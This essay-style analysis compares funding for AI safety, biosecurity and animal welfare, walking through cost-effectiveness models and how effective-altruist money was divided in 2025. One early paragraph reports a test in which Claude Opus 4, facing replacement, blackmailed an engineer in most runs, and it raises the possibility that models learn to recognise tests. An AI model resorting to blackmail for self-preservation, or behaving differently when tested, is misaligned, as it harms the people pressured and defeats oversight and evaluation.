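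A government could test its pandemic defences with drills, such as timing the delivery of masks to power-station workers or releasing a harmless tracer to see when the detection system finds it. These tests matter because planned defences can fail. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US national stockpile didn't hold enough masks for essential workers.

Laws can be checked in a similar way. Todd recalls that *The Guardian* ordered segments of smallpox DNA by post in 2006. Inspectors could place such orders before and after a law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers, and record how many suppliers refuse. That would show whether the law works against ordinary buyers, but not how many people want to build a weapon or whether a determined group could make the DNA itself.

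AI safety spending is easiest to measure by the number of people it brings into the field. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, a compilation of other groups' figures, puts the cost per person at $5,000 to $40,000, depending on the programme. So $1 million buys between 25 and 200 career changes, minus those that would have happened anyway. At $20,000 each, a recruit has to lower the chance of catastrophe by only one in 5 billion to match Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, but there is no way to tell a recruit who achieves this from one who achieves nothing. Funders can weight recruits by their ability and the importance of their research topic, but those weights are also guesses.

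Tests of AI models give more direct evidence about safety. Todd describes an Anthropic test in which the company's Claude Opus 4 model learned from emails that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model used the affair to blackmail the engineer in 90% of runs, even though Anthropic had trained it extensively not to harm people. This finding was useful, but funding such a test reduces risk only if a company changes its training or delays a release because of the result. A later model that never resorts to blackmail might have learned to recognise the test rather than become safer.

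Snyder-Beattie argues that progress is easier to measure in biosecurity than in AI safety because walls and filters work against any pathogen that has to enter a body through the air, while a safety method that works on today's AI models may fail on more capable ones.

### Safety work that speeds up AI

A more serious objection is that some AI safety work may increase the risk. Training a model to follow instructions also makes it a better product, which brings in customers and investment. Safety researchers who join AI companies can also help them build stronger models, and warnings about AI's power may attract people who want that power. If these effects make advanced AI arrive sooner, everyone has less time to prepare for it.

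Speeding up AI development even slightly could cancel the benefit of safety work. Suppose a new training method lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points but brings advanced AI forward by two weeks. If each lost month of preparation adds 0.1 points, the two effects are about equal.

Defenders of the work can reply that companies have strong commercial reasons to make models follow instructions and would soon have found such methods themselves. In that case the acceleration is small, but so is the safety benefit, unless having the method early matters more for safety than for sales. The reply is more convincing for work that companies have little reason to fund, such as outside tests for dangerous abilities or research on containing untrusted models.

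There is no agreed total for these gains and losses. Snyder-Beattie says it isn't clear whether much AI work has a positive effect, and a commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* doubted that past efforts, other than building the field, had done more good than harm. In one of Clatterbuck's scenarios, a project has a 20% chance of affecting the risk at all and, if it does, a 55% chance of lowering it. If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, the expected benefit is 0.2 × (0.55 − 0.45), or 2% of the benefit of success. If the harm is half as large, the figure is 6.5%. An estimate that counts only successes could therefore be many times too high.

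Unlike stockpiling masks, biosecurity research can also create risks. The laboratory accidents in the 2017 estimate come from research done for legitimate reasons, including experiments that made viruses spread more easily.

### The missing links on each side

There is little evidence about what animal advocacy achieves after hens leave their cages. AI safety has a similar gap in evidence between training a researcher or running a successful test and preventing a catastrophe that an advanced AI would otherwise have caused. In biosecurity, drills can test most of the steps between a grant and a protected worker, but they can't measure the chance that someone will release a pathogen capable of ending humanity.

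Extinction risk work avoids the problem of making a change in values last, since a pandemic defence has to work only when the pathogen arrives. But, as Thorstad points out, people who survive one danger still have to survive the next. Some extinction risk work also changes norms. Snyder-Beattie thinks the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria has fallen from 1–2% to perhaps 0.25%, largely because almost all the scientists who once hoped to build them now agree that nobody should. If he is right, a small campaign of persuasion has achieved an enormous amount, but the gain depends on the taboo lasting as the technology gets cheaper.

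The invented example used throughout the comparison assumed that $1 billion of extinction risk work lowers the risk by one percentage point. That is about what Snyder-Beattie's plan would achieve, but 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, the cage-free campaigns would break even by raising the chance of a good future by 0.000035 points instead of 0.035. Even the pessimistic version of the chain from hens to AI, which produced 0.002 points, then beats AI safety by a factor of more than 50. At the highest rate in Clatterbuck's surveys, the campaigns would need 0.0035 points, so the pessimistic version falls short.

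## Models that put both kinds of work on one scale

Dickens (2016), in *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection*, built a spreadsheet for choosing where to donate. It compares cash transfers, malaria nets, farm-animal campaigns, AI safety research and efforts to make AI researchers care about animals. It measures each in units of the direct benefit of giving money to poor households through the charity GiveDirectly.

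### Discounting uncertain estimates

The model starts with a prior, which is a belief about how good charitable projects tend to be, formed before looking at a particular one. It then combines the prior with an estimate for the project. The more uncertain the estimate, the less weight it gets and the closer the result stays to the prior.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a typical project is worth 1 unit, and projects vary around that with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about three. Project A has an estimate of 10,000 units, uncertain by the same factor of three. Project B has an estimate of 1 million, uncertain by a factor of ten. On a logarithmic scale, the result is an average of the prior and the estimate, in which each counts in inverse proportion to the square of its uncertainty:

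Project A: (4 × 0 + 4 × 4) / (4 + 4) = 2, or 100 units

Project B: (4 × 0 + 1 × 6) / (4 + 1) = 1.2, or 16 units

Project B's initial figure is 100 times the other project's, but its final figure is only a sixth as large. If projects vary far more, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, B stays ahead, at about 250,000 units compared with 7,800.

In the real comparison, the raw estimate for AI safety research was about 100 times the one for animal advocacy, but also much more uncertain. After the adjustment, animal advocacy was worth about 20,000 units and AI safety research about 10,000. Dickens had to raise the prior's standard deviation to three orders of magnitude before AI safety research scored higher, and thought that value was far too high.

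The result surprised Dickens, because an earlier version of the model had favoured AI safety. That version left out bad futures and some of the ways animal advocacy might improve the far future.

Animal advocacy's twofold lead is small for a model like this, and it depends on the exotic assumptions that advocacy makes a universe full of "hedonium" (happy matter, which Tomasik calls utilitronium) more likely and that such a future would be good. If advocacy doesn't make that future more likely, AI safety research becomes about three times as good as The Humane League's work. If that future isn't good, AI safety is about twice as good. Animal advocacy stays ahead even if a chicken's suffering counts for a hundredth as much as a person's. So the ranking depends less on how much chickens' suffering counts than on whether campaigning for them now makes later generations more willing to create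 hedonium.

Dickens originally found that changing AI researchers' values was better still, at about 100,000 units. According to a correction less than three weeks later, an arithmetic error had thrown the raw estimate off by several orders of magnitude. With the error fixed, this work looked slightly worse than AI safety research.

In the comments, Carl Shulman argued that many of the inputs were also badly wrong. One implied that past spending on online advertisements had already produced millions of vegetarians, which was obviously false. Under another, people were a fifth as likely to aim for the greatest possible suffering as for the greatest possible happiness. Shulman also questioned whether wider concern for tiny minds would make the worst futures less likely, because anyone who wanted to make the world as bad as possible would do so more efficiently if they knew that tiny minds could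 suffer. Dickens agreed with most of the criticisms, promised to change the spreadsheet, and lowered the one-fifth figure to one-fiftieth. The original ranking is weak evidence because it depended on a lead of only a factor of two.

### Hens now against people later

In 2023 Rethink Priorities released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model covering global health, animal welfare and existential risk. It measures results in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy human life. Users enter a range for each input, and the model draws 150,000 random combinations from those ranges.

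For an animal campaign, the inputs include the number of farmed animals, the share the campaign will help, how much their welfare will improve and the campaign's cost. The model reduces the benefit according to how likely the species is to be sentient and how much it can feel compared with a person. For an existential risk project, the model estimates how much the project changes the risk over a few decades, allowing for some chance that it accidentally increases the risk. It then counts the years of human life gained or lost, by default over the next thousand years.

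The model leaves out moral circle expansion, which Rethink Priorities says would need different inputs and different logic. It counts the hens that cage-free campaigns help, but not any change in how later generations treat animals or digital minds, which is the main longtermist reason for moral circle work. It also values existential risk projects for keeping people alive, regardless of how those people treat other beings, though that treatment is the main reason pessimists doubt that survival would be good. The model therefore compares helping animals soon with preserving human life for a long time.

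If users extend the period beyond a thousand years, existential risk projects have by far the highest expected value. But even 150,000 samples aren't enough to measure it, and the average swings between positive and negative from one run to the next. If a project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, there is an 86% chance that none of the 150,000 samples will include a success, and a single success can outweigh all the other samples. Rethink Priorities found that the average stabilizes only after billions of samples.

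Most of that expected value comes from assumptions about how long humanity will last and how fast it will spread through space, neither of which anyone can observe. Clatterbuck describes related work by a colleague, Arvo Muñoz Morán, who combined different assumptions about future risk and growth. If today's high risk is temporary and value grows with the cube of time, the future is worth 110 million times as much as it would be if risk and value per period stayed constant.

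Clatterbuck also presents a calculation by Laura Duffy that avoids this problem by counting only the next 120 to 180 years. The result depends heavily on how much hens can feel. With Rethink Priorities' estimates, cage-free campaigns avert the equivalent of 1,132 DALYs per $1,000. The nine existential risk projects that Duffy thought possible avert between 13 and 844, so the campaigns beat all of them. If hens feel much less, the campaigns avert 73 and beat only the two weakest projects.

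### Donors who dislike long odds

All these calculations assume that a donor should maximise expected value. Such a donor prefers a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people to a 99% chance of saving 10, because the expected number saved is 12 rather than 9.9. Many people would choose the safer option. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, also from 2023, tests how different kinds of risk aversion affect the ranking.

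| What the donor wants to avoid | What gets extra weight | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The worst states of the world | Extinction, or intense suffering among hens or shrimp | Existential risk projects stay 5 to 100 times ahead if their effects last at least 10,000 years |
| Achieving nothing or doing harm | Results in which the donation fails or backfires | Cage-free campaigns win, and the riskier existential risk project soon looks worse than doing nothing |
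| Relying on unknown probabilities | The most pessimistic estimates of what the donation achieves | The riskier project falls far behind, but one that will probably work and is unlikely to backfire can still do well |

A small amount of risk aversion can change the ranking. Suppose a donor will give up the certainty of saving 10 people for a chance of saving 1,000 only if that chance is at least 3%. Someone maximising expected value would need only 1%. Under one of the rules that Rethink Priorities tested, this donor should not give to any of the existential risk projects in the study.

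In a simple version of the rule, the donor raises the probability of success to the power of 1.31, so a 3% chance counts as 1%. A project that nearly always works loses little, since a 90% chance counts as 87%. But if a project has a one-in-a-million chance of doing great good and a one-in-10-million chance of doing equally great harm, the chance of good counts as about one in 75 million. The chance of harm counts as about one in 7.6 million, because the rule gives extra weight to bad results. The rule therefore ranks the project below doing nothing, even though it is ten times as likely to help as to harm.

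Cage-free campaigns remained worthwhile under nearly every rule because hens are very likely to be sentient, there are billions of them, and the campaigns have a good record. They failed only at the strongest setting of a rule that gives worse outcomes more weight, which gives even a small chance that the campaigns do great harm a lot of weight.

That result doesn't apply to longtermist moral circle work. A campaign to change how AI treats digital minds in a thousand years also offers a small chance of an enormous benefit, and it could backfire. A donor who rejects existential risk work because it will probably achieve nothing should reject that campaign for the same reason. This kind of risk aversion favours helping today's hens over both longtermist options.

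The calculations don't show which attitude to risk is right, so Rethink Priorities decided to keep calculating expected value in its own work but also to check its options against several other rules.

### Fourteen worldviews and one budget

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities (2026) announced a newer model for dividing a pooled donation fund. The model scores eight grantmaking funds under 14 worldviews, each with its own moral weights, attitude to risk and degree of concern for the future. It combines the results much as the Moral Parliament Tool does, allocating an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million.

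At its launch, the model gave about 46% of the money to animal welfare. A reader doubted that this made sense when AI might soon make existing animal charities irrelevant. The organisation's Marcus Davis replied that the model already cut the value of work outside AI by 40% for such reasons. Davis chose that figure after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes. Raising the cut to 90% would not shift much more money to AI, partly because only some of the worldviews allow funding for projects that are unlikely to succeed.

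The weight each worldview gives the far future matters more. Duffy explained that giving any weight meaningfully above zero to effects more than 500 years away can make preventing a catastrophe look overwhelmingly valuable, unless the worldview is also very averse to risk. Five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the credence between them, ignore everything more than 100 years away. The split between hens and AI safety therefore depends heavily on how plausible Rethink Priorities finds each worldview, and that plausibility can't be determined by studying hens or AI.

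Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now describes a separate AI multiplier for each fund, and six ways of combining the worldviews instead of the original nine. It also warns that small changes in how total extinction risk is split among AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons can shift a large part of the budget.

Even the best-documented inputs involve guesswork. According to the discussion under Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round*, the figure for cage-free campaigns combines Animal Charity Evaluators' estimate with The Humane League's report of 2 hens freed per dollar. Duffy multiplied The Humane League's figure by 6 to 15 to allow for later effects of bringing cage-free housing forward, then cut the result by 70% because today's opportunities are probably worse than past ones, which gives 3.6 to 9 hens per dollar. Combining this with Animal Charity Evaluators'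 estimate gives about 10, with a range of 3.6 to 29. Duffy called the 70% a rough guess but said other inputs affect the allocation more.

A commenter on the announcement, Vasco Grilo, thought the model left out effects on soil insects. Moving hens out of cages changes how much feed they need, and therefore how much land farmers use and how many ants and termites live in the soil. If those insects matter even slightly, the effect on them could be much larger than the effect on the hens, and nobody knows whether it would be good or bad. A donor who especially wants to avoid doing harm might then prefer to do nothing.

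Duffy replied that side effects like these are too uncertain to model responsibly for now. Grilo pointed out that the model does include effects on humanity more than 500 years away, which are hardly more certain. Duffy answered that researchers have frameworks for estimating those effects and at least largely agree that preventing human extinction would be good. A pessimist about the future would not accept the second point. Because the model excludes side effects, its estimate for a hen campaign also leaves out any benefit or harm from changing public attitudes.

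The model doesn't cover work on digital minds either, though Rethink Priorities lists it as a possible later addition.

### Making an aligned AI care about animals

Dickens's 2026 model comes closest to a direct comparison of moral circle work and extinction risk work. It compares animal-inclusive alignment with AI alignment in general.

The model treats the value of a dollar as inversely proportional to the cost of solving the problem it is spent on. Dickens guessed that animal-inclusive alignment would cost between a thirtieth and a third as much to solve as alignment in general. Because the field is so small, early work might also attract other people to it, which would multiply the effect of that work by 1 to 10. Both are 90% ranges that Dickens chose by intuition.

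Work on animal-inclusive alignment achieves something only if researchers solve alignment in general and an aligned AI would not be good for animals without that work.

A separate calculation puts the chance of the first condition at 12%. It assumes that solving alignment will cost between $1 billion and $1 trillion, most likely more than $32 billion, and estimates the probability that total spending will exceed that cost. Dickens might have put the chance at 20% but kept the calculated figure.

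Dickens gave the second condition a 30% chance, because an aligned AI could easily be good for animals by default. To be reliably aligned, it might have to generalise from human values, including compassion. It might also reorganise the Earth so thoroughly that no wild animals remained to suffer.

The model itself runs a simulation, but the arithmetic is simple enough to reconstruct by hand. The calculations below are that reconstruction, not Dickens's own working. If the two ranges are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, their means are 12.12 and 4.04. The advantage of animal-inclusive alignment is then:

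12.12 × 4.04 × 0.12 × 0.30 = 1.76

The published figure is an average of 1.7, with a 90% range of 0.22 to 5.1. A few very high values raise the average, so it overstates the typical advantage. The median is 1.08, and in the reconstruction animal-inclusive alignment has about a 53% chance of having an advantage.

That figure compares progress on two problems, and one of the problems might matter much more than the other. Dickens's second comparison therefore looks only at the benefit to animals. Let a good outcome for animals be worth 1, a bad one −b, and an AI takeover 0. Animal-inclusive alignment turns −b into 1, a gain of 1 + b. Alignment in general leads to the good outcome 70% of the time and the bad one 30% of the time, so it is worth 0.7 − 0.3b. The advantage becomes:

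1.76 × (1 + b) / (0.7 − 0.3b)

Dickens's range for b was 0.01 to 0.1, with a mean of about 0.04. At that value the formula gives 2.7, the same as the published result.

This comparison leaves out the benefit of general alignment to humans. If that benefit is h on the same scale, the denominator becomes 0.7 − 0.3b + h, and the two kinds of work are equally good when h is about 1.15. So a donor should prefer general alignment if they think saving humanity from an AI takeover is worth at least about 15% more than a good outcome for animals. Whether it is worth that much depends on how many humans and animals the future will contain and how much each counts.

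### Which inputs move the answer

Changing one input at a time shows how sensitive the 2.7 is to each. The ranges in the first three rows come from Dickens, who accepted that b could reasonably be 100 or more. The ranges in the fourth and fifth rows are only illustrations.

| Input | Values tried | Advantage of animal-inclusive alignment, for animals |
|---|---|---|
| How bad the bad outcome is (b) | 0.01, 1, 2, 100 | 2.6, 8.8, 53, no meaningful ratio |
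| How much cheaper it is to solve | 3, 30 | 0.66, 6.6 |
| Field-building multiplier | 1, 10 | 0.66, 6.6 |
| Chance that aligned AI is good for animals by default | 90%, 50% | 0.68, 6.4 |
| Value of an AI takeover for animals | −1, 0.3 | 1.1, 4.7 |
| Chance that researchers solve alignment | 12%, 20% | 2.7, 4.4 |
| Total cost of solving alignment | $1 billion, $1 trillion | 2.7, 2.7 |

The badness of the bad outcome, b, matters most. Once b passes 2.33, general alignment has a negative expected value for animals, because the 30% chance of a bad outcome outweighs the 70% chance of a good one. This threshold matches the −233 in the earlier example, where a good future was worth 100. A future in which people spread wild animals across many planets might be far worse than that. Dickens's low default for b assumes that the good outcome is close to the best possible one, so almost any bad outcome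 is small by comparison.

Each of the next three inputs can reverse the ranking. Setting the field-building multiplier to 1 makes general alignment about 1.5 times as good for animals, as Dickens also found. A modest change of mind about whether early work attracts other people would be enough to cause this reversal.

The total cost of solving alignment has no direct effect, because only the relative cost of the two problems matters. In practice, a higher cost would make a solution less likely, which would reduce the value of work on animals, but the table holds the chance of a solution fixed.

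The inputs may also be correlated. Dickens doubts that today's main alignment methods will succeed, and doubts that they would be good for animals if they did. On this view, if alignment succeeds, it will probably be through another method that is better for animals. Both the 12% and the 70% depend on this belief, so someone more optimistic about present methods might raise the chance of success and lower the chance that aligned AI is good for animals by default. Both changes would strengthen the case for animal-inclusive alignment.

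Dickens also acknowledged that the model treats all alignment research alike. A researcher who cares about animals could choose methods especially likely to produce an AI that cares about them. General alignment research would then help animals more than the model implies.

Dickens's top priority, ahead of both options, is to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI until people know how to make it safe. Dickens already thought that campaigning for a pause was better than further alignment research. The model gave weak evidence that animal-inclusive alignment isn't dramatically better than alignment in general, so it weakly supported putting the pause first.

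### Losses that last without extinction

The other models estimate how much good survival does. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) question whether extinction is special. They accept that future lives matter as much as present ones and will probably be good. But the usual argument that extinction is special also assumes that humanity would eventually recover from any smaller disaster, and they test that assumption against economists' population models.

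Their framework starts by assuming that governments care only about people alive today and divide their budgets sensibly. They spend on each danger until another dollar would do the same short-term good whichever danger it was spent on. A disaster that would kill half of humanity does half as much short-term harm as extinction, so the last dollar spent on preventing it must reduce its probability by twice as much as the last dollar spent on preventing extinction reduces the probability of extinction.

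A longtermist with a little extra money can then rank the dangers by one figure, which Alexandrie and Eden call the long-term value ratio:

long-term value ratio = share of all present and future lives lost / share of present lives lost

The ratio is the share of all lives lost, present and future, divided by the share of present lives lost. For extinction it is 1, because both shares are 100%. Suppose a war halves the population for 1,000 years of a million-year future, after which the population recovers completely. The war eliminates 0.05% of all lives and 50% of present ones, so its ratio is 0.001, and preventing extinction is 1,000 times as good a use of money as preventing the war. But if the population stays at half its former path forever, the war's ratio is also 1, and preventing it is as good a use of money as preventing extinction.

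Which of these happens depends on why people have children. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors of a disaster have more land each, so they have more children until the population catches up to where it would have been without the disaster. If social norms determine family size instead, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway, and the population never catches up.

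A third model, by the economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro, includes two opposing effects. After a disaster, labour is scarce and wages rise, so people can afford more children but also give up more pay to look after them. With standard values for the inputs, Alexandrie and Eden found that the population partly recovers if the disaster kills less than about 13% of people. Larger disasters reduce the long-term population by a greater proportion than they kill, which makes preventing them better value than preventing extinction. The ratio of long-term loss to initial deaths is highest for a disaster that kills about 35% of people. Alexandrie and Eden warn against reading much into these particular numbers.

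They are more confident about disasters that destroy people and capital in equal proportion. If a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the factories, each survivor has about as much capital and earns about as much as before. In economic models, survivors then have no reason to have more children, so the loss is permanent.

The same reasoning implies that enlarging today's population and capital stock would help the far future. Saving a life with malaria nets costs about $5,000, and adding one person's share of the world's capital costs about $40,000. Together, these would permanently enlarge the population by one part in 8 billion. With 10^24 future lives expected, every $100 spent this way would add 2.75 × 10^11 lives. That is over 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for biosecurity, but only about a quarter of their estimate for AI safety. Alexandrie and Eden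 don't recommend the scheme, which works only if their economic model holds forever.

A forum post about the published version, also called *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, objects that nobody can buy protection against just one size of disaster. For example, a stockpile of masks makes mild, severe and extinction-level pandemics all less deadly. The post accepts that this doesn't make extinction a special case again, since money meant to prevent extinction also prevents smaller disasters. The objection implies that projects differ less from each other, but it doesn't show which is best.

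None of this is direct evidence for moral circle work, because the framework counts only people. A trillion mistreated digital minds would not make a future count as worse. But the framework does weaken the claim that only extinction can have permanent effects, and a change in values could pass the same test. If a norm against cruelty improves animals' lives now and lasts for the whole future, its long-term effect is proportionally as large as its short-term effect. If the norm lasts 100 years in a future of a million years, the ratio of the long-term effect to the short-term effect is 0.0001.

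The assumption about governments would also have to change, because they spend much less on protecting animals than they would if they cared about animals as much as people. The best opportunities may therefore still be available, which could partly make up for a low ratio, though probably not for a factor of 10,000. So how long a change in values lasts matters as much here as in Tomasik's simple formula.

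### Information or intuition

The inputs with the best evidence tend to affect the models' results least. Going from one end of Rethink Priorities' range for hens helped per dollar to the other changes the result by a factor of eight. A different assumption about how much a hen can feel changed Duffy's comparison by a factor of 15. Different views of future risk and growth can change the value of survival by a factor of 110 million. Assumptions about how bad a bad future would be, or a donor's attitude to risk, can change a donation's estimated value from positive to negative. More data on egg campaigns would therefore improve these models but do little to settle the dispute.

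The models' results therefore largely reflect their builders' intuitions. Dickens chose most of the 2026 inputs by feel and reported that the answer matched prior intuition. Since the inputs and the expectation came from the same person, the match is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

Even so, writing the argument down showed that it had left out a factor. In September 2025 Dickens had argued that work on animals looked like the better use of an extra dollar, because there was a 20% chance of an aligned AI being bad for animals but work on the problem received much less than 20% as much money as AI safety. That argument ignored the chance that alignment fails and the work on animals is wasted. Without that factor, the reconstructed advantage in progress per dollar would be about 15 instead of 1.76. People can disagree about the 12%, but it clearly belongs in the calculation.

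Publishing a model also lets other people find its mistakes, as Shulman did in 2016. Nick Laing worried that many of Rethink Priorities' researchers had a background in animal welfare or catastrophic risk and might lean towards those causes. Davis replied that critics could look up and challenge any input they thought was biased. That is a good defence of the inputs, but it helps less with what the builders left out. Readers can dispute the weight the model gives to a hen, but they can't adjust a value for moral circle expansion because the model doesn't include one.

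A commenter on *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* wished the team had written down its predictions before running the model, so that people could see where the results differed from expectations and decide whether to revise the model or their expectations. When they differ, the first step should probably be to check the model for mistakes. The most striking result in Dickens's 2016 spreadsheet, that changing AI researchers' values was ten times as good as AI safety research, turned out to be an arithmetic error.

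## How effective-altruist money has been divided and why

Rethink Priorities' newest model would give animal welfare about 46% of a pooled fund. In practice, effective-altruist funders have been giving it about 7%.

Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimated how the movement's organisations divided about $2 billion in 2025:

| Cause | All money | Coefficient Giving | GiveWell's other donors | Everyone else |
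|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 50% | 35% | 100% | 40% |
| Global catastrophic risks | 30% | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Climate change | 5% | not given | 0% | 20% |
| Other or unknown | 5% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Total | $2 billion | $1 billion | $490 million | $490 million |

These percentages are rough, and an AI model helped produce them. The 10% for animals is probably rounded up, because a tenth of Coefficient Giving's money ($100 million) plus a tenth of the last column ($49 million) is 7.5% of the total. By the same arithmetic, catastrophic risks received about $600 million, four times as much as animals. That category is somewhat broader than extinction risk work, since it also includes nuclear weapons policy.

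These figures roughly agree with Coefficient Giving's own reports. It approved over $400 million for people and farm animals together, according to *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026), while the table implies about $450 million. Its technical AI safety team alone made more than $150 million in grants that year, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page advertising a fellowship with the team. That is about as much as the whole movement gave to animals.

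### What the records leave out

The share of effective-altruist giving that went to catastrophic risks rose from about 20% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Total giving also grew, from about $1.2 billion to $2 billion, so the amount going to catastrophic risks rose from roughly $240 million to $600 million. Nearly all of that increase came from Coefficient Giving. All other donors together gave about $100 million to catastrophic risks each year.

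For earlier years, the best evidence is a November 2025 compilation of the grants that funders publish, adjusted for inflation. In its original figures, grants for animals fell by 23% between 2022 and 2024, grants for longtermist work and catastrophic risks by 13%, and grants for global health by 9%. The decline followed the late 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors.

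The compiler first concluded that total giving was still falling in 2025 and that AI funding was displacing global health funding. Readers then pointed out that Coefficient Giving's public database might be missing half of its catastrophic risk grants for that year. The compiler had also estimated GiveWell's grants by doubling the January to June total, and the result was about $155 million less than GiveWell expected to give. With better data, the 2025 decline disappeared. Funders often publish grants months late, so the most recent year in such data tends to look too low.

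A newer website, described in *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026), makes this kind of compilation easier to keep up to date by using a script to collect whatever the main funders publish. When the site opened in February 2026, users noticed that it showed no Coefficient Giving grants after September and that its smallest grants looked like errors. Foerster fixed both problems, but the script can't collect grants that funders don't publish. There is no full split for 2026 yet.

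Funders also measure their giving differently. GiveWell (2026) reports that it raised $616 million in its 2025 reporting year and directed $427 million to programmes, while Moore credits it with $490 million after excluding money from Coefficient Giving. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors on catastrophic risks, says it directed over $50 million in 2025, but Moore's figure is about $30 million. Moore also leaves out several funders that didn't share their totals, including Macroscopic Ventures, which supports work on digital minds.

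Deciding whose money counts as effective-altruist is harder still. Many GiveWell donors want to save children from malaria and have no interest in the wider movement. If we leave out everything GiveWell raised from donors other than Coefficient Giving, the share for animals rises from 7.5% to 10% and the share for catastrophic risks from 30% to 40%. The ratio between the two stays at about one to four, so it is a better guide to this comparison than either share.

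### What leaders and members say they want

In 2026 a fundraiser for animal advocacy groups compared effective altruism's spending with a survey of leaders at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum and a 2023 survey of ordinary members. Both groups thought roughly 18–24% of resources should go to animals. By the fundraiser's count, animals got about 7%.

Coefficient Giving supplied about two thirds of the money in that count, which covered fewer funders than Moore's. It gave about 9% of its money to farm animals, so the other funders must have given only about 3%. Coefficient Giving therefore raises the average, even though it gives animals much less than survey respondents favour.

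The fundraiser suggested that donors find chickens and fish a harder cause to support than poor people. Another suggestion was that leaders' messages lose their caveats as they spread. A leader might think AI safety is somewhat better at the margin, but with great uncertainty, and listeners might hear only that it is the most pressing problem.

A reader replied that AI risk, like animal welfare, gets a smaller share of funding than the surveys favour, so enthusiasm for AI can't explain the gap. Global health is the only cause that gets more, at over twice its preferred share. This is a strong argument against the idea that AI safety is taking money from animal welfare, since both causes would gain at the expense of global health if funders followed the surveys.

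Most of the people who answered the surveys don't control the money, so there was little reason to expect their preferences to match actual spending. The surveys, from 2023 and 2024, also asked about the next five years, while the spending figures cover a single year. At least one question asked about "resources", which can include people as well as money. Among respondents to the movement's 2024 survey who worked in effective altruism, 18% said they worked on animal welfare and 42% on AI risk. They could choose several causes, and animal welfare made up 12% of all their answers. Animal welfare's share of workers is therefore closer to the preferred share than its share of money is.

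Giving animals 18–24% of $2 billion would mean $360–480 million a year, over $200 million more than they get now. It isn't clear that existing groups could spend that much well. *AWF's plan to deploy USD20M to scale impact* (2025) describes a shortfall of $11.6 million for 2026 at the EA Animal Welfare Fund, which makes small grants to animal groups around the world. Other groups, such as The Humane League, have funding gaps too, but reaching the surveyed share would probably take years and require many new organisations.

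### Why funders divide it this way

Coefficient Giving supports several causes because it has a policy of worldview diversification. That policy explains why animal welfare gets some of the money, but not why it gets 9% rather than 20%. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures, make the final decision on most of its grants.

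In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding some kinds of work recommended by Coefficient Giving, then named Open Philanthropy. According to *An update from Good Ventures*, these made up less than 5% of its annual grants, which would be at most about $33 million a year. Good Ventures also decided that, by default, it would not enter new causes. Open Philanthropy didn't publish a full list of the affected areas, but a commenter listed wild animals, invertebrates (including farmed shrimp) and digital minds.

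Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to explore research on whether AI systems matter morally, but Good Ventures declined to fund it. Research on digital minds therefore mainly lost future support from its most likely large donor.

The decision didn't shift money from animals to AI. Good Ventures kept its farm animal budget the same, so money it had spent on shrimp could go to chickens or pigs instead. It also dropped some work related to AI safety.

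Moskovitz spent hours answering critics in the comments. He explained that every cause used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time and still wasn't convinced it should come before chickens, cows or pigs. He also felt responsible for what grantees did but couldn't get to know them all. He wrote that he preferred "to leave potential value on the table" rather than continue in that position.

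The role of reputation is less clear. Moskovitz at first seemed to agree that some of the work hurt the movement's image. He gave digital minds as an example, because the topic might make people think AI safety was about conscious machines turning on their creators, as in the *Terminator* films. He later withdrew this, saying readers had misunderstood him and were reducing everything to public relations. He considered digital minds worthy of moral concern and hoped other donors would fund research on them.

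Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism for not finding the work valuable. Moskovitz replied that he generally thought all of it was valuable in expectation. Another commenter pointed out that most of the bad press about effective altruism was about work that Good Ventures was still funding.

A shortage of donors' attention is particularly bad for new fields. Open Philanthropy said it would set a higher bar for grants that might take up much of Good Ventures' time. Suppose a donor needs ten hours to understand and defend a grant, whatever its size. A $10 million grant to an established charity takes one hour per million dollars, while a $200,000 grant to an unfamiliar one takes 50 hours per million. A donor short of time could sensibly turn down the small grant even if it would do several times as much good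 per dollar.

Apart from Moskovitz's doubts about insects, these reasons have little to do with how much good the work does, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that moral circle work is less cost-effective than extinction risk work. It is stronger evidence that a small field is vulnerable when it depends on one or two people. Open Philanthropy itself called heavy reliance on a single funder a structural risk.

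In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds. Open Philanthropy was still deciding where such grants would fit among its programmes, and didn't consider the change very large because it was by then working with more donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that money from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025. The October announcement didn't mention reopening grants for wild animals or invertebrates.

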